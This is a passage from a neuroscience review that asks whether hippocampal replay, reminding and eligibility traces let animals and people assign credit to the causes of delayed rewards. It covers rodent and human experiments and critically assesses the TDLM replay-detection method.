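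They then looked at how the most strongly reactivated pairs had fired during the task. Of 163 such pairs linking CA1 to the striatum, 52 (32%) included a striatal cell that responded around the time of reward, compared with 50 of 360 pairs (14%) in the comparison group. The reactivated pairs fired together most as the rat approached the arm where it expected a reward, which suggests they carry a prediction. Reactivated pairs within the striatum fired together more after a reward in the 50% arm than after one in the best arm, as expected of a prediction error signal.

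These recordings suggest where to look for the stored values that a backup has to update during replay. But they come from three rats, and the statistics treat hundreds of cell pairs as independent evidence. Two cells firing together also doesn't establish any order, so the data can't show value moving from one place to an earlier one. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* did decode sequences in sleep and found them biased towards larger rewards.

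### What rats replay before they choose

Gain and need together predict that a rat about to run should replay the route it is about to take. Several experiments have found this, usually in tasks with a few fixed reward sites. In another experiment, rats replayed a path to a place where they had been shocked, then turned away. This also fits the theory, since the replay could have changed what they did.

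Ólafsdóttir, Carpenter and Barry (2017), in *Task Demands Predict a Dynamic Switch*, examined this more closely in eight rats on a six-metre Z-shaped track. The rats ran back and forth between the ends, with food at the corners and ends, and lost the next piece of food if they took a wrong turn at a corner. Stops averaged about 11 seconds. The paper calls the first and last five seconds of a stop "engaged" and the time in between "disengaged".

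They first identified which of the three arms each burst of activity represented, and in which direction of travel. Of 1,415 bursts in engaged periods, 62% matched the rat's direction, and 81% represented one of the two arms that met at the rat's corner. In disengaged periods the figures were 52% and 71%, no better than chance. Of the 149 engaged bursts that traced a clear path, 76% ran forwards. Disengaged replays ran about equally often in each direction and tended to cover distant parts of the track.

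Before a wrong turn, the bias disappeared. In engaged periods, 67% of bursts before a wrong turn represented nearby arms, compared with 82% before a correct turn. A classifier that used the content and strength of each burst predicted whether the next turn would be correct with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% with shuffled data. However, there were only 90 engaged bursts before errors, and the gap between engaged and disengaged replay was not significantly larger before correct turns. Distraction might also cause both the change in replay and the wrong turn. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues say that a causal link remains to be proven.

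The value account predicts forward replay of nearby places just before a run, but mostly reverse replay just after a reward. The researchers found no difference between engaged periods at the start and end of a stop, although they recorded four of the eight rats from their first day on the track, when the food should still have been unexpected.

The harder evidence comes from tasks where the goal moves. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, trained four rats on an eight-arm maze. Only one arm held a large reward at any time. A rat had to search for that arm, then keep returning to it until the reward moved without warning, after 4 to 15 rewards. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave time for hippocampal replay.

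Many of the replays during these pauses were of other parts of the maze, and the most common destination was the previous goal. While the rats were searching, the previous goal made up roughly 20% of these distant replays, compared with 12.5% if they had been spread evenly over the eight arms. The arm a rat chose next appeared only slightly more often than chance, and not in every rat, while the arm it had just left appeared less often than chance. The pattern was the same once the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it reliably.

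Gillespie and colleagues then tested whether replay could influence the next choice without matching it on average. In two rats, replay of the arm they were about to choose was equally common before correct and wrong choices, and in the other two it was more common before wrong ones. Models that predicted errors from the number of replays of each kind of arm did no better than chance. Rats were neither more nor less likely to visit the old goal after replaying it. They stopped visiting an old goal within a few trials, but replay of it peaked several trials after the reward had gone and stayed high for at least two more changes of goal.

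The timing is hard for the value account to explain. Just after the reward moves, replaying the old arm could have gain, because lowering its value would stop the rat from going there. Once the rat has stopped, gain falls to about zero, and need is low because the rat won't run down that arm soon. The results also suggest that earlier studies found replay of the upcoming route because the next destination was usually a place where the animal had been rewarded many times. On the eight-arm maze, replay of the current goal became consistently frequent only after the rat had received at least five rewards there, which suggests that the replay reflects past reward rather than planning.

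Gillespie and colleagues cite an earlier experiment from another laboratory with an even stranger mismatch between behaviour and replay. Four rats on a T-shaped maze could choose food on one side or water on the other, and they arrived hungry on some days and thirsty on others. They went to the side with what they lacked, but their replays shifted to the opposite side. The shift was present in the rest period before the session and did not reverse as the day's runs accumulated. In 13 of the 15 changes between hunger and thirst, replay before the session moved in the opposite direction from behaviour. The rats might have been preparing for the next day, when they would need the other arm, but this would explain only their replay after a session, not before it.

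In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, rats chose between arms, some of which gave a shock. Nearly all their replays occurred at the main reward site between trials, and hardly any occurred at the choice point. The replays showed no preference for safe or shock arms. One rat twice replayed a path into a shock arm and then one into the safe arm, as if comparing them, but these were only four events.

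Defenders of the value account have two replies. Daw and three colleagues argue that replay builds a map of routes to places that could become goals. Any arm of the eight-arm maze can become the goal again, so it could be worth keeping the routes to old goals fresh. *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay* adds that animals forget. If a rat has not visited a poor option for a while, its stored value for that option may drift back up towards the average, and the rat may choose it by mistake. Replaying the bad outcome lowers the value again and changes the choice, so the memory has gain even though the rat learned it long ago. In general, the less often a rat visits a place, the more the place's value needs refreshing.

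Both replies are reasonable, but with them the value account predicts replay of current goals, old goals, possible future goals and neglected places, so few findings could count against it. If replay corrects a value that is fading through forgetting, animals should visit an old goal less often after trials with replay of that goal than after trials without it, but Gillespie and colleagues found no such difference. The context account does better here without an extra assumption, because it already holds that rewarded places are easier to reactivate and that the most recently active places are suppressed.

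A third possibility is that rats on this maze had little use for values. After many sessions, they knew to return to the arm that last gave reward and to search when the reward stopped. A rat could do this by remembering one arm. Replay might then store routes for later, and its content would be unrelated to the rat's next choice. Gillespie and colleagues prefer this view. They also cite a finding that rats began to replay an efficient route well before they used it reliably, which fits learning from replay better than planning with it.

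### Interrupting and lengthening ripples

In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted ripples in awake rats that had to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped maze, returning to the middle arm each time. Whenever the equipment detected a ripple, it delivered a brief electrical pulse that silenced the hippocampus. Control rats received the same pulses a fraction of a second later, once the ripple was over. The rats with interrupted ripples were worse at choosing the outer arm they had not just visited, and this difference lasted throughout training. Their place cells still fired in the right places, and the same cells still reactivated in later sleep, so the disruption appears to have been specific to awake ripples.

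In the same year Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues (2012), in *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning*, found something similar in rabbits, which are not rodents but have much the same hippocampus. Their task, trace eyeblink conditioning, is a simple case of delayed outcomes. A signal ends, and after a gap something irritates the eye, so the animal has to link the two events across the gap. Between trials, the researchers showed the rabbits a bright light either just after ripples or regardless of what the brain was doing. Learning was especially poor when the light came just after ripples. The light did not disturb the ripple itself, but it pushed the hippocampus into a theta rhythm, so whatever a ripple contributes may depend on the moments that follow it. Because the light came between trials, the ripples it followed were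 not bridging the gap as it happened and must have been acting on something already stored.

Disrupting ripples during sleep also slowed maze learning, according to the 2018 review by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues. In 2019, Antonio Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues lengthened natural ripples by activating hippocampal cells with light, and rats remembered better in a maze task. Triggering extra ripples at random moments did not help. The lengthened ripples followed the sequence that the brain had already started and recruited extra cells, whereas the random ones contained little information about places. This is probably the best evidence that the content of ripples matters, and not only their occurrence.

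In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) interrupted awake ripples in rats on three spatial tasks that required them to memorise a new set of locations in every trial or every day. The rats did just as well with the interruptions as without, which conflicts with a simple account of credit assignment through replay. Deceuninck and Kloosterman suggest that awake replay has a slow effect that builds up over time.

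The two sets of results may be compatible. Jadhav's rats were learning a rule over days, while Deceuninck and Kloosterman's had already learned the rules and only needed to store new places. But the corridor example, in which reverse replay carries a reward back to s1 within a second or so, is much closer to the second case, because a rat that finds food once should be able to act on it soon afterwards. If awake ripples were essential for this, interrupting them should have impaired Deceuninck and Kloosterman's rats. This evidence is limited because interruption is never complete. The equipment has to detect a ripple before it can stop it, so the start of every ripple gets through, and about a fifth of the replays that Widloski and Foster found occurred without a ripple or burst to detect.

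All these experiments also change everything in a ripple at once, including forward replays, reverse replays and replays that trace no path. If performance suffers, a value backup may have failed, or the animal may have lost a memory of the route or the chance to look ahead. The result would be the same under the value and context accounts.

### Replay without the hippocampus

Interrupting the hippocampus might also leave replay elsewhere in the brain intact. Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026), in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, trained mice to poke their noses into five ports in a fixed order for a reward. Mice that had lost the dorsolateral striatum, a region important for motor skills, learned poorly once the researchers removed the guiding lights. When the researchers blocked a receptor needed for learning in that region, straight after training and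 before sleep, mice early in training fell back on average to the level they had reached a day earlier.

The team recorded this part of the striatum during the task and the sleep that followed, and used a statistical method that finds repeating spike sequences without relying on data about the mouse's behaviour. In eight mice, sequences from the task reappeared during sleep. Most lasted between 100 and 400 milliseconds. They ran in both directions, more often forwards, at speeds from more than five times slower than the original to twenty times faster.

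The researchers then destroyed the hippocampus on both sides in other mice. Seven such mice learned the skill as well as six controls. Recordings from three of them showed the same kinds of replay as in intact mice, with the same cell order, frequency and length. The only difference detected was in the distribution of replay speeds. Even in intact mice, only a small percentage of striatal replays coincided with a hippocampal ripple.

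Rewarding an animal after five correct pokes creates a credit assignment problem, because the earlier pokes must get some of the credit. Thompson and colleagues found that sequences that more often led to a reward were replayed more often in sleep, as were sequences with more errors. This suggests that any striking experience, good or bad, is more likely to be replayed. Improvement the next day correlated with forward replays that used the cells most reliably active during the task. It did not correlate with the amount of replay, which fits poorly with the idea that each replay is one more value backup. Like the studies of reward and replay in rats, these comparisons are correlational.

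The finding narrows the case that the brain assigns credit through episodic memory. Replay of a sequence in a brain region before performance improves does not show that the hippocampus, or a memory of a particular event, was involved. The finding may not apply to every skill, because other studies have found that the hippocampus supports some motor learning during sleep, perhaps when the place or order of events matters. It also concerns the dorsal striatum, whereas Roscow's recordings came from the ventral striatum, which receives direct connections from the hippocampus.

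### Changing which memory returns

To test whether a replayed path gains value, researchers need to change what is replayed and nothing else. They can do this by playing sounds during sleep. In 2012 Daniel Bendor and Matthew Wilson trained rats to go to one side of a track after one sound and to the other side after another. When they played one of these sounds quietly during sleep, the rats' replays shifted towards the side paired with it. Roscow and colleagues cite several studies in which animals or people recalled places or objects better after hearing or smelling a paired cue in their sleep. Both the value account and the context account predict better recall of a location.

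A more selective method uses a computer to decode the content of a ripple as it occurs. In 2020 Igor Gridchyn and colleagues trained rats to find food in two different environments. While the rats slept afterward, the researchers decoded ripples and cut short those that represented one of the environments. When the rats next searched for the food, they were worse at finding it in that environment and as good as ever in the other. This is the clearest evidence that replay of a particular experience supports memory for it. The rats lost knowledge of where the food was, but the experiment doesn't show whether they also lost value that replay would have spread along the path to it.

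A 2015 experiment by Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues came closest to showing a gain in value. When a place cell they were recording in a mouse fired spontaneously during sleep, they stimulated a part of the brain where stimulation is rewarding. After waking, the mouse headed straight for the place where that cell normally fired, though it had received no reward there while awake. So a reward signal that arrives while the sleeping brain reactivates a place can make that place attractive, which is the basic step Foster and Wilson's account requires.

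The experimenters supplied the reward signal, though, and they rewarded one place instead of a path. In a value backup, the reward signal would have to arise from the replay of s5, and value would have to pass from there to s4, s3, s2 and s1, none of which had ever been paired with reward directly. None of the experiments described here shows that. A test could give a rat two equally long routes to the same food, then have a computer cut short the replays of one route while the rat sleeps. If replay passes value back, the rat should afterwards prefer the other route and show a larger dopamine response at its entrance. A shock at the end of both routes would help to separate the two accounts, because the value account predicts that the rat will avoid the route it replayed, while the context account predicts only that it will remember that route better.

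## Replay and learning from delayed outcomes in people

Researchers cannot interrupt the replay of one route while a healthy volunteer sleeps, and they can rarely record from single cells in a human hippocampus. But they can teach a volunteer the whole layout of a task before any reward appears, which separates learning the layout from learning what things are worth. They can also test people who have lost the hippocampus to illness or injury.

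### Detecting replay from outside the head

Much of the human evidence comes from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the skull. MEG tracks changes millisecond by millisecond, but each sensor picks up the combined activity of many neurons, so researchers cannot pick out individual place cells to decode. The experiments replace places with pictures that follow one another in a fixed order.

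Before participants learn that order, they see every picture many times in random order. For each picture, the researchers train a classifier, a statistical model that estimates the probability that the brain is representing that picture from the sensor readings at one instant. They usually train it on readings from about 200 milliseconds after the picture appears, when classification is most accurate. They then apply the classifiers to a recording made with no pictures on the screen to get a probability for each picture at every moment.

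The next step is to test whether these probabilities rise in order. Suppose participants have learned the order A, B, C, D. If their brains run through it backwards at 40 milliseconds per picture, the probability of C should tend to rise 40 milliseconds after that of D. Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans*, describe the method that most of these studies now use. For a given lag Δt, it fits

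X(t + Δt) = X(t)β

where X(t) is the row of four probabilities at time t and β is a four-by-four table of weights. The weight in row D and column C measures how well D predicts C one lag later, with the other pictures held constant. A second regression compares this table with the task. Three of the 16 weights correspond to forward steps (A to B, B to C and C to D) and three to backward steps. The result is one score for forward replay and one for backward replay, and some studies report only the difference between them. The researchers repeat the calculation at many lags. They also shuffle the labels of the pictures to see how high the best score gets by chance.

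The score is an average over the whole recording, so the method does not produce a list of replay events as the rodent methods do. It also adds up single steps, so a step from D to C and a step from C to B count in full even if they happen minutes apart, unless the researchers run a further test for longer chains.

### A sequence that changed direction

Liu, Dolan and colleagues (2019), in *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, showed 21 people eight new pictures in a scrambled order. The day before, they had practised a rule for unscrambling other pictures, and they used it to work out two sequences of four. They never saw either sequence in full. During a five-minute rest afterwards, their brains replayed the pictures in the unscrambled order, mostly forwards, with a lag of 40 milliseconds from one picture to the next.

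Participants then learned that the last picture of one sequence brought money and that the last picture of the other did not. In the next rest, replay ran mostly backwards, again at a 40-millisecond lag. Only the rewarded sequence had reversed, and the other still tended to run forwards. Backward replay of the rewarded sequence had already appeared during the learning phase, just after participants saw the coin. *Neural Replay in Representation, Learning and Planning* (Liu, 2020), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, reports that participants saw the last picture of each sequence nine times, so unequal exposure cannot explain the difference.

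This resembles the increase in reverse replay when rats receive more chocolate, but neither result shows that replay carries value. Participants hardly needed replay to learn which pictures led to money, since they already knew both sequences. When asked later which pictures these were, they were right more than 98% of the time. People with stronger replay had not learned the order any better. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because nearly everyone had learned it well.

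### Learning about paths not taken

The group's next experiment gave replay a larger role. *Experience replay is associated with efficient nonlocal learning* (Liu, Mattar and colleagues, *Science*, 2021) reports the experiment, and the thesis describes it in detail. The task has three starting points, called arms. Each arm offers two paths of three pictures, one leading to final picture X and the other to final picture Y, and X and Y are the same in every arm. On each trial the computer picks the arm and the participant picks the path. The final picture then pays out with a probability that drifts slowly during the session.

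Suppose a participant starts in arm 1, takes the path to X and wins. The win is direct evidence about that path, but also evidence about the paths to X in arms 2 and 3, which the participant did not take. Before starting, participants knew the full layout and how often each arm would come up (17%, 33% or 50% of trials). After a win, they were more likely to head for the same final picture on the next trial, and the effect was equally strong whether they began in the same arm or a different one.

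The classifiers in this experiment identified the right picture out of 18 about 47% of the time, compared with 6% by guessing. Liu found two kinds of replay in the 29 participants just after the outcome appeared. Forward replay at a lag of 30 milliseconds mainly represented the path just taken. Backward replay at a lag of 160 milliseconds mainly represented paths in the other arms, as expected if it carried the outcome back to choices the participant had not just made.

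The model fitted to each participant's choices has a learning rate (the α of the value backup) that sets how far an outcome moves the value of a path. For paths in the other arms, the rate was 0.70 on trials with significant backward replay of the path and 0.61 on trials without it. The fast forward replay made no difference (0.61 against 0.60). The effect of backward replay is statistically significant but small. If a path has a value of 0.5 and a win counts as 1, the win raises its value to 0.85 with replay and to about 0.81 without. At the level of randomness the model estimated for choices, the participant would then choose this path over one worth 0.5 about 62% of the time with replay and 60.5% without.

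The rate of 0.61 without replay is close to the rate of 0.65 for the path just taken, so participants learned a lot about the other arms even when the researchers detected no replay of them. Either the method misses most replays, or most of this learning comes from something else.

The experiment also tested the theory of gain and need proposed by Mattar and Daw, who both worked on the experiment. Of the two untaken paths to the same final picture, the one with the higher product of gain and need showed more backward replay, but neither gain nor need alone predicted replay. Judging by their choices, participants learned faster about the path with the higher gain (a rate of 0.79, against 0.37 for the other path), but the difference between the higher-need and lower-need paths was small and not significant.

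A participant could do well at this task in a simpler way, by storing only the current worth of X and Y and working out at each choice which path leads to the better one, without carrying value back to any path. This would explain why wins transferred equally well to every arm, but not why learning was faster for paths with higher gain. The model in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* produces a similar preference by strengthening links between pictures. The abstract of the 2020 preprint by Liu, Mattar and colleagues, *Experience replay supports non-local learning*, stated that replay "facilitated" learning, but the published version only links the two. The weaker wording is right because the experiment did not manipulate replay.

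The task is also an easy version of temporal credit assignment. Participants knew from training which path led to which final picture, so they didn't have to work out which past event had caused a win. If replay moved value in this experiment, it did so across a well-rehearsed map of the paths, which need not involve the memory of any particular trial.

### How far to trust the measurements

The backward replay that was associated with better learning is the kind least like replay in rats. At 160 milliseconds per picture, it is about three times slower than typical rat replay, which takes 50 milliseconds per place. The 30-millisecond forward replay coincided with a rise in power at ripple frequencies and a stronger signal around the hippocampus. The slow backward replay came with no such rise, and its signal was stronger in parts of the cortex. Liu suggests that the slower pace might suit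 deliberate thinking during a task. That is possible, but this explanation weakens the argument that people and rats share one mechanism.

Backward replay also occurs without any reward. In *Non-feature-specific elevated responses and feature-specific backward replay in human brain*, He, Gong and colleagues (2025) showed 18 people a repeating sequence of dots moving in four directions for about half an hour. They then showed only the first or the last direction, followed by a blank screen, during which visual areas replayed the whole sequence backwards at a lag of about 32 milliseconds. They found no replay after showing a middle direction. The statistics are fairly weak, because four items have only 24 possible orders, so the shuffling test cannot give a p-value below 1/24, or about 0.042. However, the second of the 2019 experiments found something similar without rewards. Participants'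 brains replayed the abstract positions in the order "fourth, third, second, first" before they had seen that day's pictures.

A backward sequence after an outcome does not by itself show that value is moving, because reward is not the only thing that can change the direction of replay. The stronger evidence is that, in the 2019 experiment, the rewarded sequence reversed and the unrewarded one did not.

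The largest doubt is whether the method used to detect replay is sensitive enough. Kern, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, taught 30 people a network of ten pictures until they got about 80% of the questions right, then recorded their brain activity during eight minutes of rest. Only 21 participants had classifiers accurate enough to use. The researchers found no replay during rest in either direction at any lag, although they had found it in the same people during a memory test.

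To find out why, they took a recording made before the participants had seen any pictures and inserted artificial replays at known rates. Each replay was a single step from one picture to the next. The method detected them only at rates of about 80 per minute or more, or about 130 per minute under a stricter threshold. Studies with electrodes inside the human brain have found roughly 1.5 to 4 ripples per minute during rest. Earlier simulations had made the method look far more sensitive, partly because their simulated brain signals lacked the natural rhythms that interfere with the test. The sample code for one of these simulations used 2,000 replays per minute.

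Ripple counts may underestimate replay, and replays with more steps are easier to detect, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, the result is a serious problem for studies of long rests, including the 2019 study. It is less of a problem for the 2021 experiment, which looked at a short period after each outcome, when replays may come in dense bursts. Kern and colleagues recommend using such short periods. The 2021 experiment also compared trials within each person, which is safer than comparing people, because scores differ a lot between participants even when no replay is present. Kern and colleagues estimate that, even under generous assumptions, a study would need about 160 participants to reliably detect a link between replay and memory, while most studies have between 20 and 40.

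The results so far vary in both lag and direction:

| Study | When the researchers looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2019 | Rest, before any reward | Forward replay at 40 ms |
| Liu and colleagues, 2019 | Rest, after reward | Rewarded sequence backward at 40 ms, unrewarded sequence mostly forward at 20 ms |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Just after each outcome | Path just taken forward at 30 ms, untaken paths backward at 160 ms |
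| He and colleagues, 2025 | Blank screen after a cue, no reward | Backward replay at 32 ms |
| Kern and colleagues, 2026 | Rest, after memorising a network | No replay detected |

Some of this variety may be real, since the studies used different tasks and examined different moments. But testing dozens of lags in two directions gives researchers many chances to find an effect by luck, unless they predict the lag and direction in advance.

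A separate sample gives some support to the findings during rest. *Impaired neural replay of inferred relationships in schizophrenia* compared 27 people with schizophrenia and 27 without. After learning, replay at a lag of 40 to 50 milliseconds increased more in the people without schizophrenia. Across both groups, people with stronger replay had learned the sequences more efficiently, but this relationship was not significant in the healthy group alone. None of the later studies in the table repeated the 2021 task, so the evidence linking backward replay to learning still comes from one experiment.

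### Value that spreads to linked memories

A task called sensory preconditioning provides other evidence that reactivated memories pass on value, and this evidence does not depend on detecting sequences. Participants first learn that picture A goes with picture B, with no reward. They then learn that B brings money, without seeing A. Finally, they choose between A and an equally familiar picture that has no link to money. People tend to prefer A, although it never earned them money.

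Neither traces nor ordinary bootstrapping can explain this preference. Suppose a rat walks from s1 to s2 on a day without food, and is later placed directly at s2, where it finds food. By then, any trace of s1 would be gone, and the rat has not walked from s1 to s2 again, so bootstrapping has had no chance to update s1 from the new value of s2. Either the reward at s2 reactivates s1 and raises its value at once, or the rat thinks ahead from s1 to s2 when it next has to choose.

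Wimmer and Shohamy (2012), in *Preference by Association*, scanned people's brains during the reward phase with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow. The money activated the network of memories that participants had formed earlier. They reported that a later preference for the unrewarded pictures was associated with greater activity in the hippocampus, in the memories linked to the reward, and in the connections between memory and reward regions. Because this activity occurred during the reward phase, the results favour the idea that value spreads when the reward arrives, but they don't rule out that participants also thought ahead when choosing.

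Blood flow changes too slowly to show the order in which memories return, so this study cannot show whether the brain replayed B and then A or activated both together. With only one link between A and B, the order would hardly matter. The result is a correlation, like those from MEG, so participants might have preferred A even without the hippocampal activity.

### Learning without a working hippocampus

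Studies of patients can show whether a brain structure is necessary for a kind of learning. In 2013 Karin Foerde, Daphna Shohamy and two colleagues tested people with amnesia caused by damage to the medial temporal lobe, the part of the brain that contains the hippocampus. They had to learn by trial and error which outcome usually went with each cue. The patients showed no impairment when feedback immediately followed their response, but they learned poorly when it came a few seconds later. People with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the striatum, struggled with immediate feedback but not with delayed feedback.

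This is more direct evidence about whether the brain needs episodic memory for credit assignment than any recording of replay. If patients without a hippocampus had learned normally from delayed feedback, the case for episodic memory would have been much weaker, however much replay was recorded in other people. The results from the Parkinson's patients rule out the simplest alternative, that delayed feedback is just harder to learn from, because then both groups should have done worse with it.

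The length of the delay fits the evidence that eligibility traces in the striatum largely fade within a few seconds, after which the learner needs some other record of the cue and the response. *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans* (2011) used brain imaging in healthy people and found a similar division, with the striatum involved in learning from immediate feedback and the hippocampus in learning from delayed feedback.

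It is much less clear what the hippocampus does during those few seconds. It might recall the cue when the feedback arrives, as a theory of credit assignment through episodic memory requires, or it might keep the cue active throughout the delay, which would be closer to a long trace than to a memory. Patients with hippocampal damage would fail in either case, and their damage often extends beyond the hippocampus. Their difficulty also doesn't show whether replay occurs or in which direction.

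If the brain handles delayed feedback by storing episodes, people should remember the pictures from delayed trials better. *Hippocampus and striatum show distinct contributions to longitudinal changes in value-based learning* tested this in children. The children remembered these pictures slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The difference was significant in a smaller dataset that excluded the poor learners, and the paper treats the evidence as inconclusive.

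The division between the two systems is also less sharp than the patient results suggest. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* reviews scalp recordings in which a signal related to prediction error appears with both immediate and delayed feedback, though it is usually smaller after a delay. It concludes that the two systems may be partly separate but share mechanisms.

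*Probabilistic value learning in medial temporal lobe amnesia* (Palombo, Patt and colleagues, 2021) follows up earlier work in which other patients with amnesia failed to learn which cues were worth more, in a task that was not designed to test the effect of delay. If people need the hippocampus to learn values even when feedback is prompt, then patients' trouble with delayed feedback may be part of a broader problem with linking cues to value. The hippocampus would still matter for learning from reward, but the patients would no longer be clear evidence that its role is to bridge the delay.

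## When an outcome reactivates its distant cause

People with hippocampal damage learn poorly from delayed feedback, but studies of them don't show whether a healthy brain recalls the cue when the feedback arrives or keeps it active throughout the delay. If it recalls the cue, it may not need to work back through everything that happened in between. In this process, called reminding, the outcome could bring back one relevant event, and the learner could update that event's value directly.

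Ke and colleagues give the example of a driver who discovers a wrong turn several miles later. The driver probably thinks of the turn directly, without mentally retracing the drive since. A backward sweep takes longer as the delay grows. If each hippocampal replay covers six seconds of movement, sweeping back over half an hour would take 300 replays. Reminding takes one update, however long the delay. The learner still has to find the right memory, though, and the search may get harder as memories accumulate.

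Reminding can also credit the lamp at s1 in the corridor, which value backups fail to do however often the rat repeats them. If the reward at s5 brings back the memory of the lit lamp, the lamp can gain value without that value passing through s2. This works only if the reward brings back the memory of the lamp and not of something else from the same walk.

### A new drink and a late illness

Food poisoning is a good test because the delay is long and one experience is enough. Animals that fall ill after eating something new avoid it afterwards, even if the illness starts several hours after the meal, an effect called conditioned flavour aversion. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied it in mice that drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid. Thirty minutes later, the researchers injected the mice with lithium chloride,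 which makes them feel ill. Two days later, the mice could choose between Kool-Aid and water. Mice that had first tasted Kool-Aid on the day of the injection avoided it. Mice that had drunk it on four earlier days also fell ill but still preferred it to water.

To find where the brain links the flavour to the illness, the researchers stained whole brains for a protein that builds up in recently active cells. They did this after the drink, the illness and the later test. A network of regions in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one at all three stages. The difference was clearest in the central amygdala.

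Hindbrain neurons that produce the molecule CGRP signal illness to the central amygdala. Lithium chloride activates these neurons. When the researchers activated them with light half an hour after the drink, without any drug, mice came to avoid the new flavour but not a familiar one. Inhibiting the neurons' connections to the central amygdala during a real illness reduced this learning but did not eliminate it.

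Zimmerman and colleagues considered three ways a flavour could become linked to a signal that arrives half an hour later. To tell them apart, they recorded the same central amygdala neurons, about 138 per mouse, during drinking, during illness and at the test two days later. The mice could drink from two ports, one with the new flavour and one with water. The researchers moved them to a different box before the illness began, so that the original surroundings could not remind them of the flavour.

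| Hypothesis | What the recordings should show | What they showed |
|---|---|---|
| Flavour cells stay active until the illness | High activity throughout the delay | Almost all cells were less active once drinking ended |
| Illness reactivates the flavour cells | Malaise signals excite flavour cells more than other cells | Strong response in flavour cells, little in water cells |
| Illness activates other cells, which later join the memory | Those other cells respond more to the flavour at the test | No such link in water cells or unselective cells |

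The new flavour activated 34% of the neurons during drinking, compared with 11% for water. In a separate experiment, a familiar flavour activated 17%. When the malaise neurons fired half an hour later, the flavour cells responded in time with each burst of stimulation, so a slow change in mood or bodily state is unlikely to explain the response. A decoder trained on activity during drinking also detected the flavour pattern returning with the bursts, but rarely the water pattern. Lithium chloride had the same effect. In mice without malaise neurons, illness no longer preferentially activated the flavour cells, and the mice learned poorly.

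Two days later, the flavour cells that the malaise neurons had reactivated most strongly responded more strongly to the flavour than before, while those with little or no malaise input hardly changed. But when a new flavour had no bad consequences, fewer cells responded to it as it became familiar, and the pattern it produced moved closer to the pattern for water.

This is the clearest evidence so far of an outcome reactivating its distant cause, since the outcome signal itself drives the reactivation. It doesn't show that the reactivation causes the learning. The researchers turned the malaise neurons on and off, but turning them off also removes the malaise signal, so the mice would learn less under almost any theory. The missing test is to silence only the flavour cells while the mouse is ill, leaving the malaise signal intact. If the mouse still avoids the flavour, the reactivation is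 a side effect. While the study was still a preprint, The Transmitter's *‘It must be something I ate’ is hard-wired into the brain* reported that the team was testing whether the reactivation causes the aversion.

The experiment also compared the flavour only with water. Zimmerman and colleagues leave open how much more strongly illness reactivates the latest new flavour than other flavours. Testing mice that had tried two new foods would show whether the reactivation links the illness to one food in particular.

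### What marks the flavour cells

The malaise neurons excite cells throughout the amygdala, so something must make the flavour cells more responsive than their neighbours. Timothy Behrens, a neuroscientist at Oxford who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that these cells do not stay active long enough to bridge the delay, so some other signal must connect the flavour with the malaise.

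Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that a new flavour leaves a chemical mark in the brain. The activity of the enzyme protein kinase A rose in the central amygdala when mice drank a new flavour, though it hardly changed when they drank a familiar one. The rise lasted only tens of seconds, but the enzyme switches on a protein that controls genes and makes neurons more excitable, and the researchers expect those effects to last much longer. They did not measure whether the effects lasted until the illness.

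Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, propose a second candidate, the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Their preprint identifies hindbrain neurons, overlapping with the malaise neurons, that release it in the central amygdala when the animal drinks something new and again when it feels ill. In brain slices, acetylcholine made central amygdala neurons respond more strongly to excitatory input for long enough to matter in this kind of learning. Animals learned the aversion less well when gene editing reduced acetylcholine release, and without acetylcholine signalling the usual changes in the central amygdala did not appear. But acetylcholine activated cells widely in the slices, so it may explain how the amygdala stays ready to learn without explaining why learning favours the cells that respond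 to the flavour.

If either proposal is right, reminding in this case depends on an eligibility trace. Unlike the fading traces of the corridor, this one seems to form mainly for new flavours, and the malaise signal makes the cells carrying it fire again before they change. The mouse does not have to search its memories for something that resembles illness, because it is enough that the flavour was new and recent. This suits an animal learning about food, but it also means that the result may not extend to a lever press or a turn in a maze.

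When rats encounter a second taste between a first taste and an illness, they associate the illness partly with the second taste and avoid the first one less, an effect psychologists call overshadowing. Mokashe and Miller (2025), in *Competition between memories for reactivation as a mechanism for long-delay credit assignment*, built a network of spiking neurons to explain it. Each taste has its own cluster of neurons. Tasting strengthens the connections within the cluster, which then slowly weaken. During the illness the clusters take turns being active, and the share of time each cluster is active represents the strength of its link to the illness.

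The later taste has had less time to fade, so its cluster is active for longer. The two memories compete, so when Mokashe and Miller strengthened only the later taste's cluster, the first taste's cluster was active for less time, even though they had not changed it.

Competition could also explain why animals can develop a stronger aversion to the first of two tastes when the illness comes later but the time between the tastes stays the same. If the memory trace simply faded, the aversion should be weaker. In the model, both clusters weaken during the longer delay, but the gap between them can also narrow. If it narrows enough, the first taste gains more from the weaker competition than it loses by fading. This depends on how the connections weaken over time, and Mokashe and Miller chose a decay that reproduces the effect. Zimmerman's recording method could test the model's prediction that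 a second new flavour would reduce the reactivation of the first.

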